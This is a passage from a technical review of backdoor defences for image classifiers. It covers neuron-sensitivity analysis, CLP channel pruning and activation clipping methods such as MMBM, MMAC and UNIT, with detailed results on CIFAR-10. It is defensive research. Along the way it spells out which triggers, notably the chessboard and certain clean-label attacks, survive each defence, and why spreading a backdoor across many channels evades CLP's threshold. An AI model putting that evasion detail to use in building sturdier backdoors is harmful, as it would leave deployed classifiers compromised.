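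where $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ are the means for clean and triggered images. The two means are far apart in backdoor neurons and nearly equal in the others.

The model requires only a gap between the two means, so $\hat\mu$ need not be the larger one, or large at all. Zheng and colleagues say that the model rests on empirical observation and that their methods work only where it holds. It may hold less well for some triggers. They suggest that the two distributions are closer together for an attack that adds a natural-looking reflection to the image, which would explain why their defence needed more clean images against that attack.

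To say which neurons count as backdoor neurons, they use the effect of removing them. Let $L(F)$ be the average cross-entropy loss of network $F$ on triggered images, measured against the true classes, and let $F_{-k}$ be the network with neuron $k$ pruned. The neuron's sensitivity is

$$\alpha_k = L(F) - L(F_{-k}),$$

and a backdoor neuron is one whose sensitivity exceeds a chosen threshold. This is better evidence of cause than a difference in activations, since it involves changing the network and seeing what happens to the output.

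However, it tests one neuron at a time. In case A from the previous section, the target class leads by 2 on a triggered image, and pruning the single responsible channel makes the true class lead by 8. If we count only those two classes, the loss falls from 2.13 to almost zero. In case B, the backdoor is spread across 100 channels. Each has an activation of 1.5 on a triggered image and an outgoing weight of 0.2, so pruning one removes 0.3 from the target's lead, including the 0.1 that the trigger added. The lead falls from 2 to 1.7, and the loss falls only from 2.13 to 1.87. With a threshold of 1, no channel in case B counts as a backdoor neuron, even though the 100 channels together produce the entire backdoor.

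Zheng and colleagues plotted the sensitivity of individual neurons in a few layers and found that it varied with the trigger. The highest values were around 15 for the patch and around 1.5 for the reflection attack, so a single neuron mattered far more in the network with the patch trigger. Pruning as few as two neurons brought the patch's success rate below 10%.

The paper uses two indices to find neurons with unusual distributions. One measures how far a neuron's distribution is from a single Gaussian, and the other measures how far its values on clean images are from the statistics stored in batch normalisation. In the same plots, both indices picked out the most sensitive neurons, but both also flagged some whose removal hardly affected the backdoor. An unusual distribution therefore doesn't prove that a neuron has a role in the attack, and these false positives can lower clean accuracy.

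### Patch and chessboard

The main evidence on activation magnitudes comes from Wang and colleagues, who plotted the highest activation in each channel. The patch trigger raised many of these values sharply. The chessboard trigger raised them only a little, yet its attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against networks with no defense.

This is the clearest evidence that a backdoor can work without magnitude outliers. Their absence is expected near the input, because the chessboard changes each pixel value by at most 3/255 of the full range, whereas a patch can change one by the whole range. A first-layer filter's largest possible response to the patch is therefore 85 times its largest possible response to the chessboard. Later layers can amplify a faint signal, but the plot suggests that they didn't amplify this one to an extreme value.

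The plot of maxima is evidence against outliers under the chessboard trigger, but it doesn't rule out a large, consistent shift within the normal range.

The patch plot also shows some channels with large activations on both clean and triggered images, so the network apparently used these channels for both ordinary recognition and the backdoor. Wang and colleagues cite this overlap to explain why pruning neurons that are inactive on clean images often fails.

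Outliers can also be negative. Wang and colleagues replaced every ReLU in a ResNet-18 with LeakyReLU, trained it with a patch backdoor, and plotted the lowest and highest activations in the first convolutional layer. Triggered images produced both large positive and large negative values. LeakyReLU here multiplies negative numbers by 0.1, so an activation of −2 comes from a pre-activation of −20, and even a modest negative activation reflects a strong response. ReLU would set these negative values to zero, but LeakyReLU passes them to the next layer, so a defence that caps activations in such a network needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

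It is less clear how much this has to do with the backdoor. A high-contrast patch can also produce strong first-layer responses in an unattacked network, because many filters respond to edges. A large response in that layer may be a reaction to an unusual group of pixels that has little effect on the rest of the network.

### Choosing neurons that matter

*UNIT* offers the widest evidence for larger activations, covering eleven attacks and one clean network, all tested with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. In each network, the researchers used Shap, which divides a prediction among the units that contributed to it, to find the 1% of neurons in the twelfth layer that mattered most on poisoned images. They compared clean and poisoned images only in these neurons, and the poisoned images produced much larger values in the backdoored networks.

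The way the neurons are selected makes some difference almost inevitable. For a linear model, the Shap value of a unit is its weight multiplied by how far its activation is from the average. Choosing the neurons with the highest values on poisoned images therefore favours those whose activations the trigger changes a lot. No layer of a ResNet-18 has more than 512 channels, so 1% of a layer is at most about five neurons. The comparison can't show how much of the backdoor would remain without them.

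The clean network serves as a control. When the researchers put the patch trigger on its inputs and selected neurons in the same way, the two sets of images didn't separate. So the selection alone doesn't produce the gap when a network hasn't been trained to respond to the trigger. The gap also appeared with Adap-Blend, an attack designed to make clean and poisoned images overlap in a layer's features as a whole. A few neurons can apparently still separate images that overlap when all the neurons are weighted equally.

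The plots give limited information about individual neurons because they show activations after principal component analysis, which combines several neurons into each axis. UNIT also describes WaNet's activations as harder to distinguish from clean ones, even though WaNet shows a large trigger-activated change in the later measurements. Both can be true if a channel varies widely between clean images, because the trigger can then change the channel's value a lot on each image while the clean and triggered values still overlap.

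### The last hidden layer

The layer just before the classifier is a special case, since its values determine the logits through a single set of weights. Iwahana and colleagues asked what the smallest shift in this layer would be that sends every clean image to the target class. Writing $h_i$ for the layer's values on image $i$, and $w_t$ and $w_j$ for the weights of the target class and any other class, they look for the shortest vector $s$ such that

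$$(w_t - w_j)^{T}(h_i + s) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and all } j \neq t.$$

In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they compared this shift with the signed trigger-activated change, neuron by neuron, and found the two strongly similar.

Their conclusion that the change in this layer must be small doesn't follow from the trigger being small, because a sensitive network can turn a small trigger into a large internal change. The measured similarity is more informative. With only one competing class, the shortest shift is proportional to $w_t - w_j$, so each neuron moves in proportion to its influence on the target's lead. Suppose the shift has to add 10 to that lead and there are 100 neurons with a weight difference of 0.2 each. Moving all of them by 0.5 gives a vector of length 5, while adding 10 with a single neuron would require moving it by 50.

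If real triggers come close to the shortest shift, the last hidden layer should look more like case B than case A, unless a few neurons have much larger weights than the others. This is compatible with the extreme channels that Zheng and colleagues found, because a strongly responding channel in an earlier layer feeds every channel in the next one, so its response can spread across many channels before it reaches the classifier.

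## Pruning channels whose weights make them unusually sensitive

Channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP), a defence by Zheng and colleagues, prunes the channels whose Lipschitz bounds are exceptionally high for their layer.

### The procedure

CLP treats each convolutional layer separately. It starts by folding batch normalisation into the convolution. Batch normalisation multiplies channel $k$ by a fixed number, so the folded filter is

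$$\tilde W_k = \frac{\gamma_k}{\sqrt{v_k+\epsilon}}\, W_k .$$

The other terms in the normalisation only add a constant, which doesn't affect sensitivity, but the folding can change it a great deal. Suppose two filters have weights of the same length and the same $\gamma$, but one filter's output had a standard deviation ten times smaller during training. Its folded weights are then ten times as large. A channel whose output varied little on most of the training data, as a trigger detector's might, can therefore look sensitive even if its raw weights are ordinary.

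The filter for one channel contains a small grid of weights for each input channel. CLP arranges these weights as a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per grid position, so a 3 × 3 filter over 64 input channels becomes a 64 × 9 matrix. The channel's score $\sigma_k$ is the spectral norm of this matrix.

The score depends on both the size and the arrangement of the weights. If every row is a multiple of the same 3 × 3 pattern, the score equals the square root of the sum of the filter's squared weights. If the weight is spread evenly over nine unrelated patterns, the score is a third of that value.

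CLP then computes the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the layer's $K$ channels,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\sigma_k-\mu)^2},$$

and prunes every channel for which $\sigma_k > \mu + u s$. The number $u$ is the method's only setting. All the scores come from the original weights, so pruning one layer doesn't affect which channels CLP prunes in the next.

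CLP leaves out the bound's product over earlier layers, which is the same for every channel in the layer. If that product is $c$, the mean and standard deviation of the full bounds are $c\mu$ and $cs$. The condition becomes $c\sigma_k > c\mu + u\,cs$, which selects the same channels.

None of these steps runs an image through the network. The whole procedure took 2.87 seconds on a desktop processor, while the fastest of four other defences took 12.35 seconds on a graphics card.

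CLP prunes a network without determining whether it has a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues point out that the threshold is a common cutoff for outliers in Gaussian data. If the scores were Gaussian, about 0.13% of them would exceed the mean by more than three standard deviations. A standard ResNet-18 has 4,800 convolutional channels, so CLP with $u = 3$ would then prune about six of them even if the network had never been attacked.

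### The original experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. They used seven attacks on each dataset and poisoned 10% of the training data by default. Six attacks were the same for both datasets: the patch, blended, WaNet, input-aware and clean-label attacks, and the Trojan attack, which designs a trigger to activate chosen neurons strongly and then retrains the network. The seventh attack on CIFAR-10 was a patch that shifts each class to the next one instead of sending all images to a single target class. On Tiny ImageNet it was SSBA, which gives every image its own trigger.

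On CIFAR-10, with $u = 3$, CLP reduced the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.67 points, from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, with $u = 5$, the average attack success rate fell from 97.47% to 1.89%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.04 points. After pruning, the input-aware attack had the highest success rate on both datasets, at 9.88% on CIFAR-10 and 8.70% on Tiny ImageNet.

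The four rival defences each had 1% of the clean training data. On Tiny ImageNet the best of them, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), left an average attack success rate of 17.62%. The comparison on CIFAR-10 is harder to trust because, for three of the seven attacks, the paper gives ANP the same accuracy and attack success rate, to two decimal places, as another rival, neural attention distillation. That is probably a copying error, though it doesn't affect the figures for CLP.

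The paper doesn't report recovered accuracy, so it isn't clear how many triggered images the network classified correctly after pruning. CLP also performed much worse in later tests by other groups.

### Choosing the threshold without data

Zheng and colleagues tested how much the choice of $u$ matters by lowering it from 10 to 0 and measuring the attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate usually dropped to nearly zero well before clean accuracy began to fall, which left a range of workable values. Against the blended trigger, the results varied little for $u$ between 3 and 5. Even for clean-label poisoning, where the range was narrowest, $u = 3$ reduced the success rate from 100% to 2.84% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.25 points.

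When $u$ came close to zero, some attacks' success rates rose back to 100%. At $u = 0$ the rule prunes every channel with an above-average score. A network damaged that badly may assign every image to the same class, which may happen to be the target class.

The best value also depends on the architecture. For a patch backdoor in VGG-16 it was about 9, which didn't work for the other networks in the comparison. Values between 3 and 4 generally worked across the ResNet, VGG and SENet models.

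The defender can run CLP without images, but needs labelled ones to find the point where clean accuracy starts to fall. Zheng and colleagues could see both measures when they chose 3 for one dataset and 5 for the other. A defender without data has to hope that a value chosen on other networks will also work on this one.

The experiments also varied the share of poisoned data, but the row labels in the paper's table appear to be reversed. According to the text, clean-label poisoning was hardest to remove when the attacker poisoned 1% of the data, with an attack success rate of about 10% after pruning. That result is in the table's 10% row, and the results in the 1% row nearly match those of the main experiment, which used 10%.

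If the text is right, the success rate of clean-label poisoning after pruning rose as the poisoning rate fell, from 2.84% at 10% poisoning to 5.96% at 5% and 10.04% at 1%. The patch's success rate showed no steady trend, at 1.38%, 6.42% and 2.76% for the same poisoning rates.

### How many channels the rule can flag

Outlying channels raise the mean and standard deviation that CLP compares them with. This limits how many it can prune in a layer.

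Suppose $m$ of a layer's $K$ channels have a high score $b$ and all the others have a lower score $a$. With $p = m/K$, the mean and standard deviation are

$$\mu = a + p(b-a), \qquad s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(b-a).$$

Each outlier's distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is therefore

$$\frac{b-\mu}{s} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = \sqrt{\frac{K-m}{m}} .$$

The gap $b - a$ cancels, so this distance depends only on the fraction $p$ of channels that are outliers. CLP prunes the outliers if the distance exceeds $u$, which requires $p < 1/(1+u^2)$. At $u = 3$, they must make up less than 10% of the layer. In a layer with 64 channels, six equal outliers lie 3.11 standard deviations above the mean, and CLP prunes them all. With seven, the distance falls to 2.85 and CLP prunes none of them, even if their scores are a thousand times higher than the other channels'.

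Pruning can remove only a limited number of channels, even when their scores are unequal. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, implies that fewer than $1/(1+u^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie more than $u$ standard deviations above their mean. At $u = 5$, at most two channels out of 64 can lie that far above the mean. At $u = 9$, none can, so the setting that worked best for VGG-16 can't remove any channels from that network's two 64-channel layers.

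One extreme channel can also raise the threshold so much that CLP misses others. In a layer where 60 channels score 1, three score 4 and one scores 20, the threshold at $u = 3$ is 8.7, so CLP prunes only the channel that scores 20. Without that channel, the threshold would be about 3.1, and the three channels that score 4 would exceed it. Running CLP a second time would prune them, but the published algorithm makes a single pass.

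These limits matter most for a backdoor that training has spread over many channels. If 100 of a layer's 512 channels carry it equally, each lies at most about 2.03 standard deviations above the mean, however large its weights. The weights also don't have to be large, because a hundred ordinary responses can add up to an override, as in case B.

CLP may still disable a spread-out backdoor. The backdoor may depend on only a few channels in some other layer, and breaking it in one layer is enough. Pruning also doesn't need to find every channel involved. In case B, each channel contributes 0.3 to the target's lead of 2, so removing any seven of the hundred would restore the true class. But if the hundred have equal scores, CLP prunes all of them or none.

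Because of this limit, CLP at $u = 3$ removed fewer than 10% of the channels in any layer, yet this disabled most of the backdoors on CIFAR-10. Those backdoors therefore depended on a small minority of channels in at least some layers.

The same limit applies to other defences that use this kind of threshold. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of repair methods, notes that CLP shares its layer-by-layer threshold with BNP, a defence based on batch normalisation statistics.

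A defender with several networks to compare can avoid the limit. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies the score to federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model and a server combines them. Some participants may plant a backdoor, and the server has no data for checking their models. The server takes the highest 5% of scores in each layer of each model and groups the models by how similar these scores are, instead of using a cut-off. Seven equally high scores among 64 channels would then stand out, because clean models would have lower scores in the same positions.

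A defender with a single downloaded model has no other models to compare it with. Wan and colleagues also leave out the product over earlier layers, which is harder to justify in their setting because the product cancels when comparing channels of the same model, but participants' models have different earlier layers. The difference may be small in practice, since participants start each round from the same shared model.

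### Filters that are large because they are useful

CLP treats an unusually high score as suspicious, but a filter may also have large weights because the network depends on it. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) looked at both the size of filters' weights and how useful the filters were. For six attacks, including the patch, blended and WaNet triggers, they pruned the filters of backdoored ResNet-18s one at a time. They measured how much the loss rose on clean images and on triggered images, counting the attacker's label as correct for the triggered ones.

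Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters that contributed equally on clean images. Li and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. Under weight decay, the size of a filter's weights roughly reflects how much the filter contributes, and a backdoor filter has additional weights that serve only the trigger. On this account, a backdoor filter's weights are large relative to its contribution on clean images, but not necessarily among the largest in its layer.

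Some filters contributed to both clean accuracy and the backdoor, so pruning them hurts both. Li and colleagues also found that two advanced attacks, DFST and LIRA, could produce backdoor filters with small weights, which are hard to tell apart from filters the network barely uses. CLP would probably miss these backdoor filters, because it removes only channels with high scores. Li and colleagues' defence first retrains the network to shrink its clean filters so that the small backdoor filters stand out, which requires some clean images.

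### Shrinking shared patterns instead of removing channels

*Clean and Compact* (Phan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that the defender has no data, but it decomposes a layer's weights into components instead of pruning whole channels. Each component is a pattern shared across channels, with a singular value that measures its strength. The method standardises the singular values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then scales down, but does not remove, any component whose standardised value exceeds 4.

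Looking for shared patterns could help against a backdoor that is spread over many channels. Suppose 100 channels each have weights of length 0.5, all in the same direction. CLP gives each channel a score of at most 0.5, which may not stand out. Together they form one component with a singular value of $\sqrt{100} \times 0.5 = 5$. This doesn't help if the channels detect the trigger in unrelated ways, because their weights then don't combine into a single strong component.

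Phan and colleagues support the method with an experiment on a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor. Triggered images produced much stronger activations in the last convolutional layer than clean images did. As they lowered the threshold and shrank more components, activations on triggered images fell towards the clean level, while those on clean images hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between weights and activations, because they changed the weights and observed the effect, but they show it for only one attack.

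Scaling the components reduces clean accuracy somewhat, so the method ends with a short round of fine-tuning. Phan and colleagues use 5,120 synthetic images for this instead of real ones. They optimise the images until their statistics in each layer match the means and standard deviations stored in batch normalisation, then train the repaired network to imitate the original on them.

Training the repaired network to imitate the backdoored original could bring the backdoor back. The researchers therefore also make adversarial versions of the synthetic images, with small changes designed to cause errors, and train the repaired network to produce different outputs from the original on them. The original network assigned many of these altered images to the target class, so they can stand in for images with the unknown trigger.

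The table gives the results of each step on CIFAR-10, as percentages. Before any repair, all four attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time.

| Attack | Attack success, scaling only | Attack success, fine-tuning only | Attack success, both | Clean accuracy, scaling only | Clean accuracy, fine-tuning only | Clean accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 14.3 | 96.7 | 4.5 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
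| Blended | 10.8 | 85.0 | 2.6 | 88.6 | 93.4 | 90.6 |
| Input-aware | 1.5 | 99.9 | 0.9 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 93.1 |
| WaNet | 3.0 | 78.9 | 1.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 91.5 |

Scaling removes most of the backdoor, while fine-tuning alone removes little. The patch trigger had the highest attack success rate after scaling, which is surprising because it usually produces conspicuous responses.

Phan and colleagues also ran CLP on their own networks. Averaged over six single-target attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the attack success rate to 2.35% and *Clean and Compact* reduced it to 2.18%. But CLP lowered clean accuracy from 93.74% to 89.33%, a much larger loss than in the original CLP paper, while *Clean and Compact* lowered it only to 91.82%.

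The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. CLP reduced average clean accuracy from 70.05% to 51.37% over four attacks, compared with 67.06% for *Clean and Compact*. CLP did remove the backdoors, leaving an average attack success rate of 2.29%, but the loss of accuracy means that the channels with high bounds must have included many that the network needed for ordinary recognition. A higher $u$ might have spared some of them; Zheng and colleagues used 5 for Tiny ImageNet. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, CLP lowered accuracy by only 0.63 points, but the attacks still succeeded 8.08% of the time on average.

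Fine-tuning the CLP-pruned networks on synthetic images lowered their clean accuracy further, in the input-aware case from 90.55% to 70.28%. Phan and colleagues suspect that CLP had pruned batch normalisation values that the synthetic images depend on.

*Clean and Compact* also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and applies its scaling step at the end of every training epoch, so that the finished backdoor won't rely on strong components. The defence still kept the success rate below 4% for all four attacks. The paper's stated goal is for the network to assign triggered images their true class again, but like Zheng and colleagues, it reports only clean accuracy and attack success rate, which can't confirm that this happens.

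## Capping activations

Activation clipping replaces an activation $a$ with $\min(a, z)$, where $z$ is a cap, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Activations below the cap are unaffected, so a backdoor that fails under clipping must have relied on responses above the caps. Pruning a channel removes its ordinary responses along with its extreme ones. If the backdoor fails after pruning, the channel mattered, but not necessarily because its responses were large.

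How tight the caps must be to disable the backdoor shows whether those responses were abnormally large. If caps at the top of the clean range are enough, the trigger needed responses above that range. In case B, only lower caps would work, and they would also interfere with ordinary recognition. The loss of clean accuracy roughly indicates how far the caps reach into the normal range. A failed repair is easier to interpret. If a backdoor survives caps tight enough to hurt clean accuracy, it probably doesn't depend on outliers, unless the caps are tight in the wrong channels.

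### Penalising large caps

In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues introduced MMBM (maximum-margin backdoor mitigation), which learns one cap per channel from a small set of clean images. Let $g_c(x)$ be the original logit for class $c$, $\bar g_c(x)$ the logit after clipping, and $z_l$ the list of caps in layer $l$. MMBM minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|\,|Y|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c\in Y}\big[\bar g_c(x)-g_c(x)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_l\|z_l\|_2 ,$$

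where $D$ is the set of clean images and $Y$ the set of classes. The squared differences keep the clean logits close to their original values, while the penalty shrinks the caps. Wang and colleagues match logits instead of rewarding correct classification because they expect the latter to overfit when there are few images. The caps start well above normal activations and come down by gradient descent. The method adjusts $\lambda$ along the way so that accuracy on the clean set stays above a chosen floor, usually 95%.

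The first tests of MMBM used CIFAR-10, with 20 clean images per class and five triggers. Each trigger was planted once with a single source class and once with all nine non-target classes. After clipping, the chessboard attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time in both versions. In the other eight combinations, the average attack success rate fell to between 1.8% and 12.2%. For a trigger that changes a single pixel, clipping cut the success rate from about 91% to between 8% and 9%. That trigger and the chessboard are both perturbations added to the image, so being additive can't explain why the chessboard survives clipping.

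### Limiting the largest lead

MMBM penalizes large caps regardless of how much their channels affect the output. Suppose a layer has two channels. The first has a cap of 20 and an outgoing weight of 0.01 towards some class, and the second has a cap of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1. The penalty $\sqrt{20^2+2^2}$ pushes the first cap down ten times as hard as the second. Yet the first channel can add at most 0.2 to that class's lead, while the second can add up to 2.

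MMAC (maximum-margin activation clipping), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, penalises the lead itself. It keeps the term for clean logits and replaces the penalty on caps with

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{c\in Y}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\;\max_{x_{jc}}\Big[\bar g_c(x_{jc})-\max_{k\neq c}\bar g_k(x_{jc})\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the lead of class $c$ over its closest rival on an image $x_{jc}$. The maximum runs over every possible image, including ones that don't resemble any real object. In the two-channel example, if both channels are at their caps on the maximising image, this penalty pushes a hundred times harder on the channel with the smaller cap, because that channel contributes more to the lead.

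Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so MMAC alternates between two steps. First, it holds the caps fixed and, starting from random images, uses gradient ascent on the pixels to maximize each class's lead. It does this $J$ times per class (50 on CIFAR-10), because different starting points lead to different local maxima. Then it holds those images fixed and updates the caps by gradient descent. If accuracy on the clean set is above the floor, $\lambda$ goes up and the caps tighten further; otherwise $\lambda$ goes down. After several updates the old images no longer give the largest leads, so the method generates new ones.

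Because the penalty covers every class, the defender doesn't need to know the target class or whether there is a backdoor. However, the search is slow. MMAC took about 274 seconds to process a ResNet-18, compared with about 25 seconds for MMBM.

MMDF (maximum-margin defence framework) is the procedure described earlier that compares the original network with a capped copy, which here comes from MMAC. If $c^*$ is the original network's prediction, it computes

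$$S(x)=\Big[g_{c^*}(x)-\max_{k\neq c^*}g_k(x)\Big]-\Big[\bar g_{c^*}(x)-\max_{k\neq c^*}\bar g_k(x)\Big],$$

which is how much of the predicted class's lead disappears under clipping. If the lead falls from 9 to 1, $S$ is 8, and the input is suspicious even though both networks still predict the same class. MMDF fits a Gaussian distribution to $S$ on the clean images and flags an input when a value that high would have a probability below 0.5%. Only flagged inputs receive a new label.

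### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives average results as percentages, with 50 clean images per class for all three methods. (The two 2023 papers on MMAC print the same figures, so they are one set of experiments, not a replication.)

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MMBM | Attack success, MMAC | Attack success, MMDF | Recovered accuracy, MMBM | Recovered accuracy, MMAC | Recovered accuracy, MMDF |
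|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.41 | 1.49 | 2.21 | 0.09 | 86.53 | 83.57 | 86.01 |
| Blended | 95.08 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 1.24 | 86.92 | 85.18 | 86.92 |
| WaNet | 96.25 | 9.85 | 4.24 | 2.66 | 78.23 | 84.20 | 85.02 |
| Input-aware | 94.26 | 1.57 | 1.70 | 3.37 | 79.75 | 81.86 | 80.81 |
| Clean-label | 94.13 | 1.79 | 1.74 | 0.01 | 85.79 | 85.76 | 86.81 |
| Chessboard | 99.26 | 81.77 | 26.19 | 0.45 | 14.19 | 52.12 | 67.35 |

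Clean accuracy was between 88.7% and 91.6% before any defence. Afterwards it was between 86.1% and 89.1% with MMBM, 86.2% and 89.0% with MMAC, and 86.8% and 90.0% with MMDF.

For the patch trigger, MMBM's recovered accuracy is only 2.6 points below its clean accuracy of 89.1%. The evidence for the true class was still present, and capping the activations let it determine the prediction again, as the override account predicts for a trigger that works through outliers.

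On networks without a backdoor, capping activations lowered clean accuracy from 91.4% to 88.7% with MMBM and to 87.5% with MMAC, so some activations above the caps are useful for ordinary recognition. MMDF lowered it to 89.0%. MMDF changes only the labels of flagged images, so it must have flagged at least 2.4% of the clean ones, about five times the intended 0.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that a distribution fitted to so few images may be inaccurate.

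### Why the chessboard survives

Against the chessboard pattern, MMBM's caps lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 88.5%, but the attack still usually succeeded. This agrees with the activation plots described earlier.

MMAC did better on average, but its results varied greatly between networks. The attack success rate averaged 26.2% with a standard deviation of 36.5 points, so MMAC must have largely disabled the backdoor in some networks and left it mostly working in others. About 22% of triggered images were also assigned to a wrong class other than the attacker's, compared with 4% under MMBM.

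MMDF uses the same clipped network as MMAC, which still gives the attacker's answer on about a quarter of triggered images, so MMDF's 0.45% doesn't show that clipping disabled the backdoor. It does show that clipping reduces the target class's lead by an unusual amount on nearly all triggered images, even when that class stays ahead. The trigger therefore gets some of its effect from activations above the caps, but what remains after clipping is often enough to produce the attacker's answer.

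Other defences can remove the chessboard backdoor by changing the weights. I-BAU searches for small perturbations that change a network's predictions and retrains the network to resist them. Using 100 clean images per class in the same experiments, it cut the chessboard's success rate to 3.2%, with a recovered accuracy of 84.6% and a clean accuracy of 89.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest following MMBM with fine-pruning, which removes channels that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the network. In their results for what appears to be this combination, with 500 clean images per class, the chessboard still succeeded 53% to 55% of the time.

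Clipping can work against triggers that cover the whole image. WaNet's warping does, and MMAC reduced its success rate to 4.2%. The chessboard trigger isn't always resistant either. When Wang and colleagues used it to shift every class to the next one instead of sending all images to one target, MMAC cut its success rate from 89.6% to 2.4%, and recovered accuracy reached 85.7%. They don't explain the difference. Possibly, because the target class now depends on the true class, the network has to combine the trigger with the evidence for the true class, and clipping may disrupt that combination more easily than a push towards a fixed class.

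Clipping worked less well with a single source class. After MMAC, the chessboard trigger still had a success rate of 58.0%, again with a very large spread, and a recovered accuracy of 30.0%. The success rate was 16.4% for the blended trigger, four times the rate with nine source classes, and fell to 2.8% for the patch. MMDF reduced the success rates to 4.6% for the chessboard, 9.2% for the blended trigger and 0.4% for the patch, but recovered accuracy for the chessboard was still only 63.8%.

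Results were similar on other datasets, where the defender had five clean images per class. MMAC reduced the patch's success rate to 4.0% on CIFAR-100, 1.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 0.1% on the German traffic signs. The chessboard's success rate remained at 26.6% on CIFAR-100 and 19.1% on the traffic signs, where the standard deviation was 33.5 points. MMDF lowered the traffic-sign rate only slightly, to 18.0%.

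### A separate budget for each neuron

*UNIT* is also a clipping defence. It addresses attacks that hide the backdoor in neurons the network needs for ordinary images. Capping these neurons can remove the extra activation a trigger causes and leave the rest.

The defender has 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. UNIT uses four fifths of them to tune the caps and the rest to check accuracy. Each cap starts at the neuron's mean activation plus four standard deviations. UNIT then minimises the ordinary classification loss plus $\alpha\|\sigma\|_1$, where $\sigma$ is the list of all caps. This penalty pushes every cap down equally, whatever its size. After each of 50 steps, UNIT halves $\alpha$ if accuracy on the held-out images has dropped by more than 2 points and doubles it otherwise. It keeps the tightest caps that stay within that limit. This takes about 20 seconds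 for a ResNet-18.

Against the DFST attack, UNIT's individual caps worked better than a simpler rule that caps every neuron the same number of standard deviations above its mean. DFST gives pictures a sunlit look and trains the network not to rely on simple features of the trigger. Without a defence, it succeeds 99.8% of the time. Capping every neuron at 3.5 standard deviations kept clean accuracy at 90% but left a success rate of 20%. Capping at 1.5 lowered the success rate to 4%, but removed so much ordinary activity that clean accuracy fell to 40%. UNIT reached the same 4% with a clean accuracy of 91.6%. Most of the attack's success therefore depended on unusually high responses, but the rest depended on responses that the uniform rule couldn't remove without a large loss of clean accuracy.

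Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, UNIT reduced the average success rate from 98.4% to 3.2% and clean accuracy from 94.3% to 91.8%. The hardest attack was Adap-Blend, which is built to make clean and triggered images overlap. UNIT reduced its success rate from 82.8% to 15.0%. The experiments don't include the chessboard attack, a comparison with MMBM or MMAC, or recovered accuracy.

The *UNIT* supplement has several experiments that bear more directly on magnitude. One varied how much clean accuracy UNIT was allowed to lose when defending a network against the Trojan attack, which is designed to activate chosen neurons strongly. With an allowed loss of 0.01 points, UNIT cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 4.0%, though clean accuracy actually fell by 0.65 points. Allowing a loss of 10 points reduced the success rate only a little further, to 1.1%. Nearly all of the backdoor's effect disappeared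 before the caps affected much ordinary activity, which is good evidence that this backdoor depended on outlier activations.

Another experiment set excessive activations to zero instead of to the cap. Over six attacks, the average attack success rate was 15.2% with zeroing and 5.6% with clipping. (The table gives 3.2% for clipping, but that is the average over all 14 attacks.) Zeroing may have worked less well because, although it removes more of the trigger's signal, it also removes any evidence the neuron carries for the true class. The trigger then needs less signal to change the prediction.

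The results also depended on which layers were capped. Capping only the first two layers reduced the patch's success rate to 3.2%, and capping only the last two reduced it to 1.4%. For the reflection attack, the corresponding rates were 74.8% and 8.0%. DFST and Adap-Blend needed caps throughout the network, because they still succeeded 34.8% and 57.8% of the time when only the last two layers were capped.

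UNIT was much less effective against two newer clean-label attacks, reducing the success rate of NARCISSUS from 95.5% to 38.0% and that of COMBAT from 88.7% to 48.6%. The five other defences tested on them, including CLP, all did worse. The suggested reason for UNIT's weaker results is that these attacks barely change the distribution of activations, although the supplement has no measurements of this. If that explanation is right, the chessboard isn't an isolated exception.

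UNIT also requires enough clean images to estimate normal activations. With 50 images in total, the average success rate over the original 14 attacks rose to 8.4% and clean accuracy fell to 87.6%. With the same 50 images, Adap-Blend succeeded 58.6% of the time.

### Clipping without a clean dataset

Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, assume that the defender has the poisoned training set but no separate clean images. Their method keeps the images in each class whose labels the trained network predicts with the lowest loss. It then uses those images to learn activation caps with MMBM's objective, and retrains the network's last layer.

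A backdoored network is very confident about poisoned images, so they may be among the images with the lowest loss in the target class. If they are selected, the term that preserves logits would help to preserve the backdoor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned images can be selected, and limit the selection to 2,500 images, or 250 per class on CIFAR-10.

The danger had little effect in their tests. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, clipping on the selected images left attack success rates of 28.1% for the patch, 28.5% for the blended trigger and 20.2% for WaNet. MMBM left 28.1%, 29.1% and 20.2%. Retraining the last layer lowered the rates to 6.6–8.9%, with clean accuracy of 83.4–86.9%.

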